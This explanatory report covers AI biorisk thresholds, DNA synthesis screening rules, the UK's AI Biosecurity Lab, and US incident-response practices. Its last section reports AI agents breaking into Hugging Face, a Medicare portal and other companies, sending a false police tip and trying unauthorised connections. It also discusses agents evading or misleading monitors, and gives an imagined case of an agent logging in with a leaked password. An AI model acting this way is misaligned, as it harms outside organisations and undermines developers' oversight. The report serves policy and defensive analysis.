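A developer often can't tell whether its model has crossed the threshold for dangerous capability. It can be fairly confident that the model hasn't if it does badly on expert questions, but a model that beats the experts may or may not be dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as the first model at the High level in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

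This is probably the right order, because needless refusals for some scientists are less serious than the irreversible damage that could follow if the company isn't cautious enough. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* makes a similar point, saying that OpenAI was already putting safeguards in place while it invested in further laboratory studies. It also describes hiring biologists with advanced degrees to help create and check test data, and having experts attack the safeguards in realistic scenarios.

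Anthropic began with a scale of general safety levels. It first applied one of these, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under ASL-3, Anthropic used fast classifiers to block dangerous conversations as they happened, and slower, more powerful classifiers to search afterwards for attempts to get past the fast ones. It exempted some users from the restrictions because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that most customers don't.

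By September 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and a model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain one. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and focuses on groups that already have money and expertise. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

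Those two statements can both be true, because helping a capable group with a known weapon is different from helping it invent a worse one. But telling them apart takes a lot of judgement. Nobody can safely run a trial in which teams of experts try to make a novel weapon, so Anthropic has to rely on substitutes, such as written plans and specialists' opinions. Two careful people could see the same evidence and disagree about whether the model could help invent a worse weapon.

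### Who decides when a threshold has been reached

In each of these schemes, the company that sells the model sets the threshold, chooses the evidence and makes the decision. It loses money if it delays a release or blocks too many questions, so it has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably. It can also change the scale, as Anthropic did when it replaced its safety levels. This does not mean that either company has abused its power, and OpenAI's early use of the High level was cautious. But customers and governments must largely trust the company's judgement.

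In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for governments and companies to agree on fixed triggers before a crisis. He gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They checked hospital data, found no unusual rise in cases and decided not to alert the president. Agreeing on the signal in advance reduced the risk of both missing a pandemic and reacting to a false alarm.

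Panjabi complains that AI has no such signs. The voluntary White House accord that large AI companies signed in autumn 2026 calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards, but in his view it still largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposes to watch for three things:

- someone without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement;
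- an order for a dangerous genetic sequence that an AI system designed;
- proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work.

He proposes a measure for each. For the first, he wants independent evaluators to red-team models before release, so that the public does not depend on what companies choose to disclose. For the second, he wants ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools, and for the third, wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. His list does not include models answering dangerous questions, because he thinks the barrier that matters is between knowing something and being able to do it in a laboratory.

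The developers had answered part of this criticism before Panjabi made it. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI as saying in June 2025 that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. OpenAI also says that outside groups test its models before release and help to validate its approach. Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, and its chief executive has asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. These are substantial replies to the charge that companies do nothing until disaster strikes. They don't resolve Panjabi's main complaint, because the company still decides what to do about any problem that outside testers report.

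But his triggers would need more precise wording to work. For bird flu, officials could look for sustained spread, which has a fairly clear meaning, but it is less clear what would count as AI solving a problem that used to require an expert. UK AISI's finding that models troubleshoot better than PhD-level experts might already qualify, while the Active Site trial's results of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent would suggest that the trigger was still some way off. A company and its critics could therefore cite different results to dispute whether the trigger had been met.

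A trigger could instead be a specific result on a particular test. For example, governments and developers could agree that if a model at least doubles beginners' success in a standard set of harmless laboratory tasks, the developer must restrict access until an outside team has tested its safeguards. The exact cutoff would be arbitrary, and the trial would have to be much larger than Active Site's to measure a doubling reliably. Someone would also have to pay for the trial and repeat it as models improved. But the rule would prevent the developer from choosing the standard after seeing the result.

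## DNA synthesis screening and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards, or downloads a model without any, still needs physical material to turn a design into a pathogen. A company that makes DNA to order may be the last one able to refuse them. Screening by these companies works the same way whether an AI model helped the customer, refused to help or played no part.

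### Checking the order and the customer

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. A careful supplier first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match alone doesn't show bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may legitimately need part of a virus.

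In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Many companies screen voluntarily, but one that skips the checks may win business from them. Gammack therefore wants the government to make screening compulsory.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA synthesis screening and record-keeping. Leaders of American DNA companies also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from one of the letter's organisers. The signatories saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors, as quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now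 coach amateur virologists*. Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff cited the letter when he wrote to the White House science adviser about the same danger (Ossoff, 2026).

Screening gives AI developers a second barrier if their own safeguards fail, and it also covers people who use a stolen model or a rival's open one. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that the burden falls mainly on DNA companies, so screening requires very little of AI developers. Governments can intervene through screening without knowing what anyone asked a chatbot, and the records could help investigators trace material after an attack.

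### When a sequence looks unfamiliar

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble those already known to be dangerous. But two proteins can do the same job even if their sequences differ considerably. Scientists use AI design tools to find such variants, for instance to make a more stable drug. The same tools could produce a version of a toxin whose sequence is quite unlike the original's.

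In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that widely used screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. The team made none of the proteins, so only computer predictions indicated which versions might still work. Before publishing, the researchers alerted government officials and the software's makers, several of whom updated their products. The updated software caught nearly all the versions that seemed most likely to work.

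The team borrowed this procedure from cybersecurity, where researchers often report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data and methods. This cooperation is encouraging, but a software update won't solve the problem permanently because the design tools keep improving.

Suppliers could instead judge a sequence by what it does. This would catch some threats that resemble nothing on a list, but predicting function from a sequence is difficult, and a cautious program would flag more harmless orders for staff to investigate. American officials had planned to move to a standard based on function on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that eleven days before that date, officials had still not issued the promised guidance on applying it.

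Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) have spent years promoting screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, they expect better software and wider rules to make the DNA supply much safer. But they warn that technical advances, including AI agents, could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and they are prepared to put their effort elsewhere if that happens.

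### The American rules

DNA companies wrote the first common rules. In 2009, a group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026).

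Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House science office released a screening framework in April 2024, which it presented as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology (OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2024). Scientists who took federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

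On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework and asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group ARI welcomed the request for legislation in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because Congress could extend screening to buyers who receive no federal funds. Officials missed the deadline for the new framework by 15 months, which left suppliers unsure what they would have to do.

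The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines, only from certified suppliers.
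- Suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that NIST has verified for all orders above a short minimum length.
- New benchtop machines must refuse a job unless verified software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The screening software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

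The biggest improvement is that suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. NIST will also red-team the screening software and the suppliers. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

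However, the policy binds only those who take federal research money. A private laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and the threat of losing a grant is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will decide to screen all their customers. Those that sell to both federally funded and private customers may find this simpler than running two systems, but NTI sees little reason for a supplier with only private customers to bear the cost.

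Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, 王 reports. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require it. Endy worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. NIST's slow progress on its AI security overlays suggests this worry is reasonable.

No federal law requires every supplier to screen, and a later president could rewrite the policy. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is backing it. A House bill introduced on 31 August went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*,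 2026). Both bills were still pending in mid-November and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

### Britain, the EU and China

Britain issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urged ministers to introduce "robust safeguards around DNA synthesis". In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a wider biotechnology law, which needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments.

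Buyers can order DNA from abroad, so one country's rules protect it only partly. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which recommended putting screening on the agenda for AI talks between the American and Chinese governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that screening could also spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States may adopt American requirements. This could work well for large exporters, but companies that sell only in their own country would have no reason to change.

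### Other layers of defence

In August 2026, RAND proposed a strategy that combines nine measures, because someone might get around any one of them. Steph Guerra, its lead author, said the measures should create enough difficulty along the whole route to an attack that the attacker is detected, disrupted or deterred. The RAND team planned for disasters at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, so even a small chance that one measure fails would matter.

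Harvard's Belfer Center took a similar approach the same month. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers prevention, detection, working out who was responsible, response and recovery. It puts DNA screening under prevention, along with controls on AI models and biological data. The title refers to the idea that an attacker has less to gain from striking a country that can quickly contain the damage.

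Detection and treatment also help against natural outbreaks, and they don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous order. But health agencies often notice a disease only after it has begun to spread. A Belfer Center paper suggests monitoring wastewater, sampling the air and sequencing genetic material to shorten the delay. Software might, for example, sort through thousands of harmless sequences in wastewater to find an unfamiliar virus that is becoming more common. Britain's new laboratory is meant to work on this part of the problem.

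### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 and called it the world's first dedicated organisation of its kind. The announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists what each partner will contribute.

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
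| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, with trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research partnerships; it "will look to provide" trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI models for biology, and technical expertise |

The lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. It will support the UK government's Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which links public laboratories for human health, animal health and defence. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for health emergencies and for drugs designed by AI.

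The government gave the lab no role in screening DNA orders or testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. UK AISI already tests the models and received another £120 million in the same package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. A further £65 million will go to biological surveillance and countermeasures. The government has yet to name the lab's director, site or opening date. Even if the lab speeds up vaccine design, trials and manufacturing will still take time.

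### What the lab gains from the companies

Trusted access may be more useful to the lab than the credits. It lets approved users, such as vaccine researchers, do work that a company's safeguards would block for most customers. OpenAI will provide trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for organisations working on defence against biological threats. The lab will have to guard its accounts, since anyone who took one over could get help that the safeguards would otherwise block.

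AI developers arguably ought to help pay for defences against biological threats, because their products may raise the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that no company can deal with dangers such as novel biological threats alone, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Google DeepMind already had its own programme on biological threats, with more than 15 partnerships, when it agreed to work with the lab (The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*).

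Credits are less flexible than money, since the lab can't use them to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. The companies set the prices of their own models, so providing £100 million in credits probably costs a company much less than £100 million. Credits also encourage researchers to build their methods around the donors' models, so the lab could face a large bill or a lot of rewriting when the credits run out.

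Counted at face value, the companies' contributions may make up two-thirds of the £300 million announced. UK AISI has firmer funding. By May 2026 the government had backed it with £360 million of public money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), although it too relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

### How independent it will be

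The government describes the lab as "an independent, non-profit organisation" with enough autonomy to move as quickly as a leading AI company. A scientific advisory committee will draw on universities, industry and charities. The independence the government describes is mostly from the civil service. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) likewise presents the lab as part of a strategy of setting up AI bodies outside government departments. The government did not explain how the lab would handle a disagreement with OpenAI or Anthropic.

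Matt Clifford, Anthropic's head of international affairs and formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, responded for the company. He praised the government's foresight and said the lab would contribute to the safe deployment of AI. He did not discuss the lab's independence in the remarks that Reid quotes.

The conflict of interest would be more serious if the lab judged whether its donors' models were safe to sell. Its researchers may still learn things a donor would rather keep quiet, such as how easily a model gives dangerous help, and they would need to be able to tell UK AISI without asking the company first. The government could make this clear by publishing the donation agreements, including any limits on what the lab may disclose and the conditions under which a company can withdraw its support.

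The lab has some protection because it uses several suppliers, and the government hopes to add philanthropic money. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. An order like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 could leave the lab without some of its best tools during an outbreak, even if the developer wanted to keep providing them.

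## Incident practices after AI agents broke into outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that AI agents they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. This time the danger came from inside the developers' own networks rather than from thieves or customers. American officials responded with private talks, a one-page accord, a task force and, in October, ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents.

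### The incidents

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

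At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic mainly blamed mistakes in the test setup. Because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, the test machines were connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Meta also disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents.

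These details come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. It reports that the four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The writer's own count is over 80, but the article gives no breakdown. Some of the cases involved no break-in. For example, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

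### The Medicare notification

The victims included Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent gained access to the agency's Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. On 6 October, OpenAI admitted to a parliamentary hearing that its response was "not good enough".

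OpenAI told the government about the access 84 days after it happened. For at least the first 44 days, the company didn't know what had happened. It then took between 10 and 40 days to give notice, depending on when in August it found out. A promise or even a legal duty to notify victims can shorten only the second delay, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. Shortening the first requires better monitoring.

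Some of OpenAI's delay may have been reasonable. It probably had many agent records to go through after the Hugging Face attack, and a company should be fairly sure a breach happened before telling a government about it. But OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning and corrected it later. Until the agency heard from OpenAI, it had no reason to change passwords or look for anything the agent had left behind. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar, so an agency with that policy would by then have had six days left to save its records of 18 June.

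### From private talks to an accord

The administration's first response was mostly private. On 4 August, officials went through the new testing framework with the developers, but testing before release is too late if an agent breaks out during training. People at the companies told CNN that the administration had not chosen anyone to lead its dealings with them (Gold, 2026, *White House to meet with top AI companies*).

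Other officials pressed OpenAI publicly. The day before the meeting, 15 Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack and wrote that the company might have violated state consumer protection laws, Khaleej Times reported. The House cybersecurity committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it later that month.

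On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits":

- It monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
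- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord has the advantage of covering training, the stage when several of the summer's incidents could have been stopped. But each company can choose its own auditor, whose findings go to the company's board, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories did not agree on a single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government, the public or a victim about an incident, so OpenAI could have kept all of these promises and still taken 84 days to contact Australia.

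Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

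### A task force without CISA

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

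By May 2026, CISA already had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the administration had proposed cutting its budget by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman who chairs a House cyber subcommittee, said the administration had weakened the agency and that Congress should be expanding it. His Democratic colleague James Walkinshaw argued that small infrastructure operators and local governments depend on CISA because they often can't afford to defend themselves.

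This matters for incidents caused by AI agents because the victim may be a hospital or a water company that has never dealt with an AI developer. An intelligence chief can get information from the NSA quickly, but he lacks CISA's contacts among such organisations. CISA still had some role in the subject, and published the incident practices with NIST and the NSA twelve days after Trump's announcement.

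### What counts as a control incident

The three agencies released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October. The document follows up on the AI Action Plan's recommendation on incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted that recommendation in *AI Incident Management* at NIST's workshop in May. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said the practices were particularly for unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards.

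The agencies first had to define a new kind of incident, the control incident. In a control incident, one or more agents must take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and these actions must compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. They can be "explicit or implicit", so a developer can't dismiss an incident just because it had not explicitly forbidden what the agent did. Whether an action was "significant" is more open to dispute.

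A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it. For example, if an agent tries to reach a forbidden server and the network blocks it, the attempt does no damage, but the developer learns that the agent will try to reach that server.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source rather than the target, as the computer system is in ordinary cybersecurity, according to a law firm's summary in National Law Review. Earlier definitions did not account for AI as the source. The definition used in CISA's 2024 exercise, quoted by SecurityWeek, covered only incidents that endangered the AI system itself, another system that it enabled or created, or information stored on them. The Medicare portal was none of these. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, presented at NIST's May workshop, Nelson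 (2026) still matched the working definition only to cases where AI was the victim or target.

The new definition also covers harm outside computer networks. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, misuse of physical machinery and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The false police tip would presumably qualify, even though the model did not break into any system.

### When an attacker is behind it

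An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, or if a saboteur trained the model to misbehave when given a signal, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

Counting cases where an agent follows an attacker's orders as control incidents would make it harder to tell how often agents depart from their instructions on their own, which is the new problem. The two also need different responses. After an attack, the developer has to find out how the commands got in and stop them, whereas after an agent exceeds its limits on its own, the developer has to look at how it trained the model and whether similar agents will do the same.

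TechRadar objects that this exclusion leaves a blind spot for companies that use agents. A victim suffers the same damage whether or not an attacker directed the agent, and usually can't tell which happened from its own logs. The developer may not know either until it has read the agent's records. An attack through an agent is still a cybersecurity incident, so any law that requires reporting such incidents applies. But a developer that is unsure should probably treat the event as a control incident until it has found an attacker. Waiting to classify the event before shutting the agent down would be a mistake.

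The Anthropic incidents are also hard to classify. If a developer asks an agent to attack simulated companies and a real company turns out to be connected to the test, the agent may have been following its instructions as it understood them. The agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident, but careful investigators could still disagree about whether the agent exceeded its task or the developer gave it the wrong target.

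### The ten practices

The practices follow the usual order of incident response, from preparing for an incident to reporting it.

| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access their task needs |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Hold drills and assess risks before a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Watch the model, its software, the computer and the network |
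| Detect | 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Save model versions and records of the agent's actions |
| Respond | 6. Stopping the activity | Shut down the agent and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Check that new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Tell the organisation whose system the agent entered |
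| Report | 9. Notifying government | Meet legal duties, then share more voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Informing the public | Publish details as early as feasible |

Much of this is ordinary good security, and the agencies built it on NIST's existing guide to incident response, SP 800-61. Some of it is new. The agencies expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the developer's defences, and they recommend treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitors. Many monitors are AI models that read what the agent writes, so an agent could in principle write something that misleads them.

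The Vanguard USA reported that CyberScoop called the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments where developers test models. NIST may split a revised SP 800-61 into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also wants to set up a community where organisations can compare incidents. Participants at its May workshop warned that agent failures may happen faster than people can respond, which is a reason to make at least the first shutdown automatic.

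### An imagined incident

Suppose a developer is training an agent to repair business software. The agent works for many hours at a time in a closed test environment, and training rewards it when the repaired program passes tests. An engineer has accidentally left a working password for a payroll company's server in one of the files.

**Prepare.** Before the run, the developer assesses its risks and senior managers approve it. Each agent gets a temporary machine and can reach only a short list of internet addresses, through a gateway that records the traffic. The list includes the payroll company's address because its public manuals are useful for the task. The developer takes particular care to prevent agents from copying the model's weights or running a copy of the model unobserved. It also has people and other AI systems attack the controls before the run, but they fail to find the password.

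**Detect.** The agent finds the password, logs in to the payroll company's server and copies some real records to test its repair. The developer's written list of what each agent may do doesn't include logging in to outside accounts. A monitor that reads the agent's actions raises an alarm. If the monitor had failed, the agent might still have set off one of the developer's canaries, such as a fake file that no agent has any reason to open. The logs are stored where the agent can't change them.

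**Respond.** The system automatically stops the agent and pauses others like it. The temporary machine would normally be erased, so staff first save its contents, the model's weights and a time-stamped record of everything the agent did, including attempts the controls blocked. People check the main facts, and a model from a different family reviews the record, since a closely related model might make the same mistakes. The reviewers find that two other agents had found the password but hadn't used it. The developer also investigates these cases as possible near-misses.

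The developer then has to deal with the password. According to TechRadar, the agencies ask a developer to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", but this password belongs to the payroll company. Only that company can cancel it, and it doesn't yet know it needs to. Telling the company quickly is therefore part of stopping the incident as well as reporting it.

To recover, the developer rebuilds the environment from clean copies, removes the password and narrows the list of addresses. It then replays the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new controls would stop them. Managers record the remaining risk and decide whether to restart.

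Training creates a problem that ordinary software doesn't have. If the stolen records helped the agent pass its tests and it received the usual reward, training would make similar break-ins more likely. But if the developer penalised the agent each time the monitor caught it, the agent might learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies ask for a "training-safe" recovery, which neither reinforces the break-in nor teaches the agent to avoid the monitor. In this case the developer could discard the run, return to a version of the model saved before it, and keep the monitor's alarms out of the reward. Discarding the run may waste some expensive computing time.

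**Report.** The developer tells the payroll company what the agent did and when, and gives the company's security staff the relevant records. If the agent passed through another firm's server on the way, the developer should tell that firm too. The developer makes any reports the law requires. It can then send CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center a voluntary account, which should explain which system the agent entered and why it acted as it did. Finally, it publishes what it safely can.

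### What could make the practices bind

A customer can write the practices into a contract. Participants at NIST's May workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A large customer such as a bank could require a developer to report any control incident within two days and pay for the damage. But a contract protects only the parties that signed it. The payroll company in the example had no contract with the developer about the agent, and Services Australia was not running the agent that got into its portal. TechRadar advises such organisations to make sure a developer can find the right person to warn.

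Insurers have more reason to care about harm to outsiders, because they may have to pay for it. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits could ask whether the developer runs drills and stores logs out of the agents' reach, and charge more if it doesn't. According to National Law Review, the new definitions are likely to appear in insurance questionnaires. However, insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been few of this kind. A very rich developer could also go without insurance and pay any claims itself.

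The White House accord promises outside auditors, who will need a standard to audit against, and the ten practices are an obvious candidate. An auditor can plant a canary, ask for the record of the last drill, or check whether managers approved a run before it started. These checks would provide much firmer evidence than a general statement that a company's controls are "robust". Their value would still depend on which auditor the company hires and what the board does with the report.

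Courts could give the practices some force without any new law. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a National Law Review summary says the practices are likely to become a benchmark for that. But the summary also advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep some of the findings out of court. Companies that do this may share less with victims and the government, even though the practices call for sharing timelines, transcripts and lessons.

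### Europe's mandatory reports

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still report under the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

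If the Medicare portal had been European and the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 5 September even if it had only found out on 31 August. If it had found out at the start of August, it would have had to report more than a month before it did. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed. The report would also have gone to the regulator, which would then have had to warn the health agency or make OpenAI do so.

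The rule might not have applied. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An incident in which an agent briefly enters a government portal and reads little may not meet that definition. It is also unclear how far the duty covers a model that a developer is still testing and hasn't put on the European market.

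The American practices are broader. They explicitly cover training, apply even when there is no serious harm, and invite reports of near-misses, which the European duty leaves out. If companies followed them fully, officials would learn more than the Commission will. But companies can ignore them without penalty, and a reporting rule is most needed for the embarrassing incidents that companies want to hide.

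The two approaches can be combined. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots can voluntarily report near-misses to NASA. The aviation regulator generally agrees not to use these voluntary reports to punish pilots, and it helps that NASA has no power over their licences. Pilots have sent in a very large number of reports.

A similar arrangement for AI would need a recipient that companies trust with bad news. CAISSI is a reasonable choice because it tests models but doesn't regulate them. However, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). After the export controls on Fable 5, a developer may hesitate to send CAISSI a candid account of a near-miss if it could quickly reach officials who can take a model off the market. The NSA, the other recipient, decides which models the government's testing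 framework covers, so it isn't neutral either.

### Pressure for rules

Members of both parties in Congress want the government to do more. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a letter that Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton on 18 November. The senators said that AI was making it easier to find and exploit software flaws and that "our defences are not keeping pace". They asked for strong security standards for autonomous agents and faster work on defensive AI tools, and said the country could not "rely on individual companies" to solve the problem. The month before, they had asked Clayton for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defence.

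One of their examples was a control incident, or close to one. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that during testing a Chinese-developed Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. Whether this meets the agencies' definition depends on whether somebody built that behaviour into the model, which is hard for outsiders to establish. The case also shows the limits of an American reporting scheme, since the model's developer was Chinese and the company testing it was Canadian.

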